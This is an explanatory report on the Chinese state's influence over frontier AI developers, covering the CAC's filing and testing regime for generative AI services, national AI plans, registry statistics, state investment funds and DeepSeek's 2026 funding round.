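# Chinese State Direction of Frontier AI Development and National Champions

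## China's leading AI developers and the state bodies that steer them

Private companies build China's most capable AI models. The state owns none of the leading developers outright, but it decides whether they may offer chatbots to the public, invests in some of them, pools computing power, influences which chips they buy, and can restrict their staff's travel and foreign investment in them. Chinese officials have used similar powers to consolidate some industries around a few favoured firms, and have let dozens of firms compete in others. It is not yet clear whether they will steer AI towards one or a few state-backed lines of frontier models, or allow many.

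A *frontier lineage* is a line of top-tier models whose developer does its own pre-training, the first and usually most compute-intensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. The developer must not build on another company's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model. A software firm that downloads one of Alibaba's Qwen models and adapts it to hospital records therefore has no frontier lineage of its own. A *national champion* is a firm that the state favours with money, resources, contracts or protection so that it leads an industry. *Consolidation* is a fall in the number of independent frontier lineages, through merger, state selection or the exit of rivals. A country can have champions without consolidation. For example, Beijing could favour four developers without reducing the number of lineages. Consolidation could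 also happen without any official decision, if start-ups ran out of money.

The number of leading Chinese developers determines who has to be persuaded or regulated to prevent dangerous AI. If a single developer held the Chinese frontier, a regulator in Beijing, or a foreign government negotiating limits on training, would have to deal with only one group of managers and inspect one set of computers. With eight developers, the least careful could undo the caution of the rest, and each would have a reason to hurry. But a flaw in a single dominant model would appear in every ministry, factory and phone that ran it, whereas separately developed models should tend to fail in different ways. Having several developers gives less protection against shared flaws than their number suggests, because developers who train on the same data, or who practise distillation (training a model on the outputs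 of a stronger one), can end up with the same faults.

### The developers

Seven companies make up most of the cast.

| Developer | Main models | Owner | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Controlled by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer | Hangzhou |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Publicly traded e-commerce and cloud group | Hangzhou |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Start-up with venture investors, Alibaba among them | Beijing |
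| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | GLM | Publicly traded company that grew out of Tsinghua University | Beijing |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Private owner of the video app Douyin; founders, staff and investment funds hold the shares | Beijing |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Publicly traded owner of the messaging app WeChat | Shenzhen |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | Publicly traded start-up | Shanghai |

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can fund training with profits from their older businesses, while the start-ups depend much more on investors. In *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments from the Stanford-based project DigiChina, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society listed Zhipu and MiniMax among the firms that had recently gone public, and expected Moonshot to follow. Other companies, including Baidu and Huawei, also train large models. There is some dispute over how many of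 these companies count as independent frontier lineages.

Geography gives the state some of its influence. In *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026), the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES described talent, capital and policy support gathering around the seat of political power in Beijing. But four of the seven companies have their headquarters in other cities, whose governments have their own ambitions.

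### Who does what in the state

The Communist Party sets the direction for AI in China, partly through commissions of its Central Committee. These are small bodies of senior leaders that outrank the ministries, and no single ministry runs AI. The Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023, oversees research policy. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, oversees the internet. The State Council, the cabinet under the premier, turns Party decisions into government policy. For example, the Central Committee adopted recommendations for the latest Five-Year Plan in October 2025, the government drafted the plan from them, and the National People's Congress, the legislature, approved it in March 2026.

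Below that level the work divides roughly as follows:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and its content, and runs the filing procedure that a generative AI service completes before it opens to the public. It doubles as the office of the Party's cyberspace commission, so the same officials serve Party and state.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), successor to the old planning commission, drafts the five-year plans, reviews large investment projects and coordinates AI policy across the government.
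- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) looks after chips, telecoms and manufacturing.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology manages national research programmes.
- The Ministry of Commerce controls exports of technology and has a say over foreign investment.

In 2017 the State Council put the office for carrying out its AI plan inside the science ministry, but in 2025 it chose the NDRC to coordinate its next big AI policy. This change of lead agency fits a shift in aim from catching up in research to using AI across the economy.

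City and provincial governments matter more than an outsider might expect because they have budgets, land and investment funds. Chongqing's AI plan for 2026 to 2030, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (Chongqing Municipal People's Government, 2026), sets a target for core "intelligent economy" industries of more than 250 billion yuan by 2030, although none of the seven developers has its headquarters in the city. In *China’s Approach to AI*, Haiqing Yu (2026) describes provinces and cities competing to attract talent and invest in favoured technologies. She calls the whole arrangement "managed pluralism", in which the state builds and governs the stage on which companies compete. If she is right, mayors who had funded a local developer would resist a decision in Beijing to merge developers.

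### Laws, plans, guidance and leaks

Evidence about what the Chinese state wants from its AI developers comes in forms of very unequal weight.

Laws and regulations are binding on companies. The legislature, the State Council or a ministry publishes them, so a company can read what it must do and what happens if it does not comply. The CAC's rules on generative AI are an example.

A state plan is a published statement of priorities, written primarily for officials. The current Five-Year Plan is meant to set out the state's strategic intentions and the government's work priorities, according to its preface in Sinocism's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a machine translation of the March draft. Triolo thinks China's five-year plans long ago stopped being plans in the old sense and are now high-level guidance. A company that ignores a plan breaks no rule, but it may miss the money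 and contracts that follow.

Window guidance is informal instruction in which an official calls in or telephones a company's managers and tells them what the agency would like. The agency publishes nothing and often puts nothing in writing. The term comes from central banking, where officials used the method to steer commercial banks' lending. A company that needs the same officials' goodwill for its next approval has a strong reason to comply, and the agency can deny giving the instruction or drop it without having to repeal a rule. Yu gives an example from the chip industry, where officials have used informal guidance, alongside formal tax breaks and procurement mandates, to move state-linked clouds and data centres away from Nvidia's products.

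Window guidance usually becomes known through press reports that cite anonymous sources, such as "people familiar with the matter". These reports are often right, and several independent ones are much stronger evidence than one. But a source may know only part of what happened, mistake a proposal for a decision, or have their own reasons for wanting the story published. Official documents are good evidence that the state announced something, but much weaker evidence that it followed through.

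### What the national plans ask for

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) is the oldest of the texts still in force. It set goals for Chinese AI to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, lead in some technologies and applications by 2025, and make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its targets for the core industry were 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. MIIT's *Three-Year Action Plan* (2017) followed in December with more concrete measures for 2018 to 2020.

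One basic principle of the 2017 plan is "market-dominant" development, in which companies choose the technical route and lead on product standards, while government handles planning, policy support, regulation and ethics. But another principle is to use the socialist system's capacity to concentrate forces on major undertakings. The State Council also wanted several globally leading AI enterprises and brands in fields such as drones, speech recognition, smart robots and smart cars, but it named no companies. Large language models did not yet exist in their present form, and the plan lists natural language processing only as one of eight general technologies for research. The plan did set up a national AI megaproject, but it was for basic theory and common technologies in general. The plan's closest reference to general intelligence is a research goal for systems combining people and machines,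 whose learning and reflection should "approach or exceed human intelligence levels".

Eight years later, the State Council issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually known as "AI Plus". The document is mostly about using AI. In it, the State Council asks provincial governments and ministries to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The target is for more than 70% of the relevant users to have adopted new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030, but the text does not define how to measure adoption.

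One of the document's fourteen numbered items covers model development. In it, the State Council promises support for "multi-path technology exploration", new model architectures, more efficient training, and better ways of testing what models can do. Elsewhere in the document, it backs open-source communities, "patient capital" for AI, and better systems for managing state investment. Support for several technical paths is more consistent with having several developers than with having one, though a single large laboratory could in principle pursue them all.

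Ministries then wrote versions for their own sectors, such as the National Development and Reform Commission and National Energy Administration's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025). The manufacturing version includes a numerical target, which is rare in these texts. According to a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), officials undertake to promote the deep application of three to five general-purpose large models in manufacturing. This target covers adoption in one sector and doesn't limit how many companies may train models, but it suggests that the drafters had a small group of suppliers in mind.

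The third text is the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), which covers 2026 to 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, counted 52 mentions of AI in it for DigiChina, up from six in the 2021 plan. The new plan's AI chapters cover computing power, algorithms and data, then applications, then regulation. The planners want more computing clusters and a study of whether to build very large ones. They want general-purpose and specialised industry models to develop side by side. They also intend to improve algorithm filing and safety assessment.

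This plan mentions general AI briefly, in half a sentence that calls for exploring "development paths" for it after a list of multimodal models, agents, robots and swarm intelligence. The consultancy Trivium China, in *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention artificial general intelligence. The writer Johanna Costigan gave the mention less weight in the DigiChina collection. She noted that the Chinese term can equally mean "general-purpose" AI, and that the government's work report for 2026, which sets the tasks for a single year, omits the subject. She concluded that Beijing regards it as a worthwhile longer-term pursuit but has not staked the future on it.

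A second passage appears in EUCLERA's *15th Five Year Plan*, another English translation, where a box on frontier science includes the task of building a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". This comes closer to a general-intelligence project than anything else in the three texts. But it appears at the end of the entry on brain science, which is largely about studying the brain and treating its diseases. The entry on AI in the same box covers chips, software, algorithms and data governance. The task is listed without an institution, budget or date. It reads as one research aim among dozens and has little in common with a national effort to build such a system first.

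None of the three texts names a single developer to lead, and none sets up a general-intelligence project with an organisation behind it. But the Five-Year Plan does leave room for favourites. The planners count "leading science and technology enterprises" among the country's strategic scientific forces, alongside national laboratories and research universities, and promise such firms priority when they build national research platforms. Companies that lead state research tasks are to have more freedom over technical routes, partners and spending. The planners also intend to refine the "race-track" method of choosing who does the work, in which several teams work on the same problem and the state compares their results, a process that can still end with one winner.

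The plan's language about mergers mostly concerns state-owned enterprises, and none of the seven developers is one. In the chapter on ownership, the National People's Congress calls for strategic reorganisation of these enterprises and the concentration of state capital in key industries. In the same chapter, it calls for private firms to have equal access to resources and a chance to lead major national research tasks, and in the preceding chapter it calls for stronger antitrust enforcement.

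Charles Sun of Yale, also writing for DigiChina, concluded that the state does not direct firms to build specific models or adopt particular chips, and instead shapes the conditions in which they choose. The published texts support his claim about models, but his claim about chips is hard to reconcile with the informal guidance that Yu describes, which the plans do not mention. A plan that names no companies can also be a poor guide to state policy. The 2017 plan named none, but within four months the science ministry had announced a "national team" of firms.

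## The filing regime: how a model is cleared for public use

A developer must complete a procedure with the CAC before it can lawfully open a chatbot to the Chinese public, whereas it can ignore a five-year plan. If the company runs its own model, officials test the model before issuing a filing number. This procedure is the closest thing China has to a licence for AI developers, so it is the most obvious place for the state to limit how many there are.

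The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) regulate services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. The CAC and six other central bodies issued the Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They do not cover companies, universities and laboratories that develop or use such models without offering them to the public. A company therefore needs a filing to open a model to the public, but not to train one.

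Article 17 requires a provider whose service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities. The CAC took the phrase from its earlier rules on recommendation algorithms. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 and reports in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that officials in practice apply the phrase to almost any chatbot or image generator that the public can use. Some people in the industry told Bit Wise that officials had also asked for filings on products meant only for business customers.

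The filing procedure began as a notification, since the 2022 recommendation rules gave companies ten working days after launch to file. The 2023 Measures use nearly the same wording, but officials built a second, much tougher procedure for generative AI alongside the old one. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the algorithm registry grew into a cornerstone of Chinese AI governance through repeated rounds of policymaking, not by edict from the top leaders. One lawyer Bit Wise interviewed expected formal law to catch up with practice later.

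### From application form to published number

Guangzhou's industry bureau publishes a guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, that sets out the filing process for a company that has trained a chatbot. The company normally completes the older algorithm filing as well as the large-model filing, though Bit Wise's interviewees regarded the older one as largely a formality. For the large-model filing, the company notifies the provincial office of the CAC and receives a form. It then assesses its own model and assembles a file containing a security assessment report, the user agreement and privacy policy, the rules its data annotators follow, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.

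The company also creates test accounts for the officials. One has the service's extra moderation layer on and another has it off, so the officials can see what the model produces without it.

The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the office is not satisfied, the company amends the paperwork or adjusts the model and submits again. Once satisfied, the office sends the application to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews the documents again and conducts its own technical review. The company receives a filing number if it passes this stage and has to file again if it fails.

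Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices test models themselves or only forward the paperwork, and practice may differ between provinces. According to the Guangzhou guide, the Guangdong office does its own testing. Some of the lawyers had heard that the CAC gives the testing to outside agencies, but could not say which ones. The process usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model, according to Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has studied the registry.

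After approval, the CAC adds the service to a public list. The provider must display the model's name and number prominently or on the product's details page. Bit Wise described continuing contact between the CAC and providers after launch, much like the agency's dealings with ordinary content platforms.

Scholars have disagreed about whether to call this registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, reported lawyers' observation that many firms now only register their security assessments with local offices and need no licence. Matt Sheehan wrote that officials had made registration closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The interviews support Sheehan's view. Officials get access before launch and can keep a product offline, and an applicant may go through several rounds of fine-tuning before they accept its registration.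 But one lawyer pointed out that it is not really possible to fail, since a company can always adjust its model and try again. An applicant can therefore wait a year without receiving a refusal it could contest.

### What the tests measure

Since 1 November 2025, models have been assessed against a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it does not bind companies as a law does. But its drafters wrote it to support filing and registration, so applicants have good reason to follow it. Three of the seven leading developers helped draft it: DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba (through its cloud business). Baidu, Huawei's cloud business, China Mobile and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also took part.

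The filing standard lists 31 safety risks in five groups. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting violence or pornography, and spreading false and harmful information. Nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial, including infringement of intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to services with higher safety needs, such as those in medicine or finance.

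A provider then builds a keyword library and three banks of questions, and testers draw samples from the banks.

| What the provider prepares | Minimum size | How testers use it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library, updated weekly | 10,000 words | Spot checks and filtering | None |
| Questions that may elicit risky content, updated monthly | 2,000 | At least 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
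| Questions the model should refuse, updated monthly | 500 | At least 300 checked by people | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer, updated monthly | 500 | At least 300 checked by people | Refuses at most 5% |

Politics and discrimination carry the most weight. The question bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in those categories, but only 20 for each of the others. A model cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics at all, so its developer has to train it to talk about China acceptably, which is harder than training it to refuse. The questions that a model should answer have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and it may decline no more than 15 in a sample of 300.

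A developer may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". Checkers also read at least 4,000 items from the finished training data, of which 96% must be clean. They then run software over at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of that portion must be clean.

The pass marks don't depend on who owns the developer, how much computing power it used, or how capable the model is. None of the 31 risks deals specifically with help for hackers, biological weapons, or a model acting outside its operator's control. The developer of a frontier model therefore faces much the same test as a hospital contractor with a small fine-tuned one. CSET's editors doubted that officials could enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

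### Penalties for skipping the procedure

The CAC's April 2023 draft included fines, but the final Measures do not, as PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) explained. Where existing laws do not provide a penalty, officials first seek correction from the provider, and order it to suspend its service if it refuses or the breach is serious. For a company with tens of millions of users, suspension would cost far more than most fines.

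Enforcement has since become more active. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), of the Chinese law firm Fangda Partners, warn in *China Trends and Developments* that the CAC may take down services that have not filed, particularly those with many users or illegal content. They also mention the founder of the AI service Alien Chat, who faces criminal prosecution over AI-generated pornographic material. That case concerns the content, and a filing would not necessarily have protected him. Chongqing regulators penalised four AI providers under the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations*. In April 2026, the CAC began a national campaign against abuses in AI applications, according to a client bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

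### Filing and registration

A product that calls another company's already filed model, usually through a programming interface, has an easier route. The local cyberspace office handles it by registration (*dengji*) instead of filing (*bei'an*), and under the Guangzhou guide, the applicant does not have to submit a security assessment report. English-language accounts often translate both words as "registration", so readers can easily confuse the total number of registrations with the total number of filings.

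Whether a provider has to file or can register depends on its control of the model. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a company that sells market-entry services, a developer with its own foundation model has to file, as does anyone who alters a model's weights or runs an open-weight model independently. A provider whose application only adds prompts to a filed model can usually register instead.

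The CAC publishes running totals for both. Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, took the earliest figure from a CAC report. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* has the totals for the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) has those for the end of 2025. The 2026 figures come from notices that the CAC has issued every two months. Digital Policy Alert reported the February figures in *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 证券时报 (Securities Times) reported those for April and June in *国家网信办：5月至6月新增120款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, and 第一财经 (Yicai) reported those for August in *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The October figures are in the CAC (国家网信办) notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*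 (2026).

| End of | Total filings | Total registrations | New filings a month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | not given | |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 | 20 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 | 37 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 | 24 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 | 36 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 | 60 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | 62 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 67 |

In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with applications. The CAC cleared 446 filings in 2025, about 37 a month, and 497 in the first ten months of 2026, about 50 a month. The pace rose through 2026, and in September and October the agency cleared 133, twice as many as it had cleared by the end of 2023.

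Registrations grew faster still, by 520 in the same ten months compared with 330 in 2025. New registrations have outnumbered new filings since July, with 224 in September and October. More and more Chinese AI products therefore run on a model that another company has filed. The lighter procedure may encourage this, since a small company can save months of testing by calling Qwen or DeepSeek instead of running its own model. If so, it moves the market slightly towards fewer models, though the companies it deters from running their own would probably not have reached the frontier.

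### Who files, and where

Qian's *China's AI Landscape* is the most detailed study of these records. She assembled more than 6,000 entries, up to November 2025, from two official lists. One covers generative AI services, which she divided into models that an organisation had trained or fine-tuned and services that deploy an existing model. The other covers "deep synthesis" algorithms, the individual functions that generate text, images, audio or video, and she used it to see what the leading developers were building. Since generative AI filings and registrations totalled only 1,183 at the end of 2025, most of her entries must be deep synthesis algorithms.

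Private companies have filed most of the models and deployed most of the services since 2023, and Qian found no sign of a reversal. State-owned enterprises have filed few models. Inspur has seven, China Telecom five and China Mobile three. Universities and government bodies tend to file specialised tools, such as CivilGPT, from Tongji University's civil engineers, and a Guangxi government information centre's model for legal coordination with South-East Asia. Public hospitals had deployed five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks seven customer-service bots. Qian concluded that state bodies were filling gaps left by private companies and were mostly not competing at the frontier.

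Filings also respond to events in the industry. Filings for new models peaked about six months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and filings for new deployments peaked about three months after the release. This timing is consistent with companies rushing to respond and then waiting for officials.

Five provincial-level regions (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang) account for more than 80% of development and deployment in Qian's data, and the top three for more than 60%. Later local announcements suggest a similar concentration. Beijing had 325 filings by 28 October 2026, according to 千龙网 (Qianlong) in *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Guangdong had 194 in early September, according to 界面新闻 (Jiemian) in *广东省新增1款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), and Shanghai had 171 in mid-July, according to 第一财经 in *上海市新增2款已备案生成式人工智能服务 Apple智能在列* (2026). Together, the three make up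 55% of the national total for October, even though the Guangdong and Shanghai figures are older.

Talent and money explain much of this concentration, but local governments also pay companies for filings. Qian found dozens of cities in the five regions offering one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (roughly $70,000 to $715,000) for each filing. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its maximum reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for foundation models trained on more than 10 billion tokens, the word fragments that models learn from. Frontier developers train on trillions of tokens, so a company can meet that condition with a model far from the frontier. Several governments also offer compute vouchers.

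Qian compares these rewards with the roughly $535,000 that MiniMax reported spending on rented computing for its M1 model. That money paid for a late stage of training, not pre-training, so a filing reward would not finance a line of frontier models. It would pay for a good deal of fine-tuning, though, and city officials can then cite the number of filed models as proof of local innovation. Qian suspects that some filings exist mainly because of the subsidy.

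She titled her article "a free-for-all, not a central plan". The free-for-all is well supported, but the absence of a central plan is harder to establish from a registry, because officials who steered a company through its investors or its chip supply would leave no trace there. Her argument that most leading developers favour commercial products over a race for general intelligence has a similar weakness. A company with one very powerful model and twenty shopping tools would have many more entries for the shopping tools, even if it spent most of its money on the model.

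### Why filings are a poor count of frontier developers

Most of China's 1,245 filings have nothing to do with the frontier, so they don't represent hundreds of rival model-makers. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial Application Scale* (2026) reports that, of the city's first 201 filed models, developers built 92 independently and made the other 109 by fine-tuning models already on the list. Those 109 don't count as frontier lineages under the definition used here. Even 92 is far too high a count, since only three of the seven leading developers have their headquarters in Beijing.

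On 15 July 2026 the CAC announced seven filings for AI services that run on phones, according to 新华网 (Xinhua)'s *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). 新浪网 (Sina)'s *上线在即？Apple智能完成生成式人工智能服务备案* (2026) lists them as belonging to Apple, Huawei, Xiaomi, Samsung and other phone brands. Apple's service runs on Alibaba's Qwen, as Alibaba confirmed to reporters, and Nubia's carries the name of ByteDance's Doubao. The total number of filings rose by seven, but at least these two added no new model lineage.

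The registry also misses much of what happens at the frontier. Officials record a model family once, when the developer first files it, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry. A new version does not add to the count, even if it is far more capable. Under the national standard, a provider organises its own safety assessment after an important update. The registry excludes models that companies use only internally, military research, and services offered only abroad. Qian lists all these gaps and adds that dates in the registry run about three months late and that her datasets are not perfectly clean.

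The number of models released gives a rough idea of how many are missing from the filings. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) reported 1,509 Chinese large models released by July 2025, twice the number of filings that the CAC had cleared even by the end of that year. The two totals measure different things, and some of the unfiled models came from researchers who never meant to open them to the public. Bit Wise notes that the technology news site 36kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024, 60 of them built by academic institutions.

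### Could officials use the filing regime to pick winners?

The CAC has the power to use the filing process to favour a few companies. It could hold up applications, raise the pass marks or accept only developers from an approved list, and it might not need a new law for any of this. Bit Wise's interviewees described a procedure that changed within months and could differ from one applicant to the next, and that vagueness would make it easier for officials to favour particular companies if they wanted to.

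Exclusion would hurt some developers more than others. A developer without a filing number could still train models, sell abroad, publish its weights and do at least some business with Chinese companies. Another company could download those weights, fine-tune them and file the result. ByteDance would lose a great deal because its Doubao chatbot is a mass-market product. A laboratory that cared mainly about research and open-weight releases could continue as long as it had money.

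So far, officials have used the regime to control content and have shown little interest in limiting how many companies pass. The Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* judges that information control is the government's top priority, and that providers have lighter pre-launch duties for AI's other risks. The national standard supports this view. In August 2024 Zhuang Rongwen, then head of the CAC, promised to streamline filing and cut companies' compliance costs, and the agency has since cleared more than a thousand services. Beijing also has not stopped cities from paying companies to file, as it probably would if it wanted few companies to pass.

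The rising total is weaker evidence than it looks, because the CAC could approve many hospital assistants and still hold back a serious rival to a favoured developer. The outcomes for frontier developers are better evidence. All seven appear in Qian's records, so the CAC has not shut any of them out, though they may have had difficulties.

The CAC publishes only successful filings, so it is unknown whether the agency initially rejected any of these companies or kept them waiting. Z.ai and MiniMax filed nearly a year before the other start-ups. Qian attributes this to their technical readiness and skill in dealing with regulators, but the dates alone don't show whether the others applied late or officials made them wait.

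The best-documented delay involved Apple Intelligence, for which Alibaba, a frontier developer, supplied the AI model. Early in 2025 Apple and Alibaba submitted several jointly developed AI products to the CAC. By June the applications had stalled amid trade tensions between China and the United States, according to a Financial Times report relayed in iClarified's *Apple AI Launch in China Delayed Amid Approval Roadblocks and Trade Tensions* (2025). At the end of March 2026 a software fault briefly switched the service on for some Chinese users, and Apple confirmed that it was still going through the regulatory process (Ma, 2026, *Apple fixes glitch that enabled Apple Intelligence access in China*). A Shanghai lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval* thought the fault exposed Apple to administrative penalties. The CAC cleared the service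 on 15 July, more than a year after the first reports of a delay (Tolomia, 2026, *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout*). The usual wait is two to five months. The approval covered phones, and Apple's filing was extended to iPads and laptops only in November, according to 第一财经's *“Apple智能”生成式人工智能服务新增苹果平板、笔记本电脑两类场景，已完成备案* (2026).

The CAC had no evident objection to Qwen, which Alibaba had filed long before. If the Financial Times was right about the cause, officials held up an Apple product for foreign policy reasons, and could in principle hold up a Chinese company's product for industrial policy reasons. But this is one newspaper's account, and the case may not apply to Chinese companies because Apple is an American company in the middle of a trade dispute.

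Officials use the procedure to favour Chinese models over foreign ones. According to a second-hand account in Apple World Today, a senior CAC official said that foreign device makers could expect a "simple and straightforward" approval if they used Chinese models that had already passed, and a long and difficult one otherwise. Apple took the first course, but found the process far from simple. The Fangda lawyers also say the CAC is more cautious about products that depend on foreign services. This preference protects all of China's filed developers from foreign competition at home, without favouring any one of them.

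## State investment and the choice of favoured firms

Any developer that passes the tests can get a filing number, but officials choose which companies receive public money and official titles. The science ministry made the first of these choices in AI in November 2017, when it asked four companies to run "national open innovation platforms", each in a different field. Baidu got self-driving cars, Alibaba's cloud business got city management, Tencent got medical imaging and iFlytek got speech. The Chinese press called them the national team. SenseTime, best known for facial recognition, joined in 2018 for computer vision. In August 2019 the ministry added ten more companies, including Huawei, JD.com, Xiaomi and the camera maker Hikvision, bringing the total to fifteen.

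Being named a platform company brought a firm more prestige than money. The company was supposed to open its tools in its assigned field to smaller firms and researchers, largely at its own expense.

The list was a poor forecast of who would lead Chinese AI. Only two of today's seven leading developers, Alibaba and Tencent, were on it. The ministry could not have chosen MiniMax, founded at the end of 2021, or DeepSeek and Moonshot, founded in 2023, and Z.ai was about two months old when the ministry added the last ten companies. ByteDance's absence is harder to explain, because its apps already depended on machine learning in 2017. The ministry also divided AI by application and set up no platform for general-purpose language models, which few people then expected to matter so much. Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek and SenseTime were on the list and now train such models, but they have fallen behind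 companies that were never on it.

### How state money reaches a developer

The central government invests mainly through funds. The most important for frontier AI is the National AI Industry Investment Fund, registered in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. Nearly all of that came from the third phase of the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a chip fund known as the "Big Fund", which gets its money from the finance ministry and the large state banks.

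Cities and provinces have funds too. Beijing's city government set up a 10 billion yuan AI fund in 2023. Unlike managers of central funds, city fund managers usually want the company to open an office in the city, hire people there and pay local taxes. They may therefore back a developer that the central government has shown no interest in, or one with its headquarters elsewhere.

State banks mostly support AI companies through loans. In January 2025, Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan of finance over five years to companies across the AI supply chain. Chinese law largely stops commercial banks from buying shares in industrial companies directly, so they invest in equity indirectly. Several of the biggest, including Bank of China and Agricultural Bank of China, own tiny stakes in DeepSeek through the National Green Development Fund, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股*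 (2026).

State-owned companies can be investors, customers or both. China's three state telecoms operators put DeepSeek's models on their clouds within weeks of the R1 release. This brought DeepSeek a lot of attention but not necessarily much income, because anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer. Z.ai had more to gain from state customers. Before it went public in January 2026, it earned most of its revenue by installing models on clients' own machines, so a contract with a ministry or a state-owned group would bring it substantial income.

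### What control a stake buys

An ordinary share entitles its owner to part of the profits and usually to a vote. DeepSeek's main operating company is a limited liability company. Under China's Company Law, such a company needs two-thirds of the votes to change its articles, issue new capital or merge, and shareholders with a tenth of the votes can demand a meeting. Shareholders with less have little formal power unless a contract gives them more, such as a board seat or a veto over certain decisions.

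A contract can also leave investors without votes, usually by setting up a limited partnership that pools their money and holds the shares. As limited partners, the investors supply the cash and collect the returns. A general partner runs the partnership and casts its votes, even if it has invested almost no money of its own.

Special management shares, often called golden shares in English-language reports, attach large rights to a tiny stake. The Party proposed them in 2013 for state media groups that were turning into companies, and officials later applied them to private internet platforms. Typically a state-linked investor buys about 1% of the subsidiary that holds a platform's licences, and receives a board seat and some say over content. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including an investment fund that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had helped set up, bought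 1% of one of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiaries and named one of the subsidiary's three directors. ByteDance has said the arrangement is a condition of its Chinese media licences and does not affect its business abroad. The company runs its Doubao chatbot through a different subsidiary, so this seat gives the state no formal vote on how ByteDance trains models.

A 1% state holding can therefore give the state almost no influence or quite a lot, depending on the rights attached to it. The same uncertainty applies to DeepSeek, where the state's voting stake is even smaller.

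### DeepSeek's June round

DeepSeek took no outside money for its first three years and relied on Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. In the spring of 2026, Liang decided to seek outside investment. He wanted to pay for computing capacity and better staff benefits, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek also decided to raise money because it was alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

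DeepSeek has never announced the round. Most of what is known about its terms comes from a mid-June report in The Information, *DeepSeek Closes Record $7 Billion-Plus Funding with Unusual Deal Structure*, which cited two people with knowledge of the deal. 陈 (2026) summarised the report for Chinese readers in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*. The round raised more than 50 billion yuan. Liang was the largest investor, putting in 20 billion of his own money. Tencent invested 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and JD.com, the games company NetEase and the venture firm IDG Capital 3 billion each.

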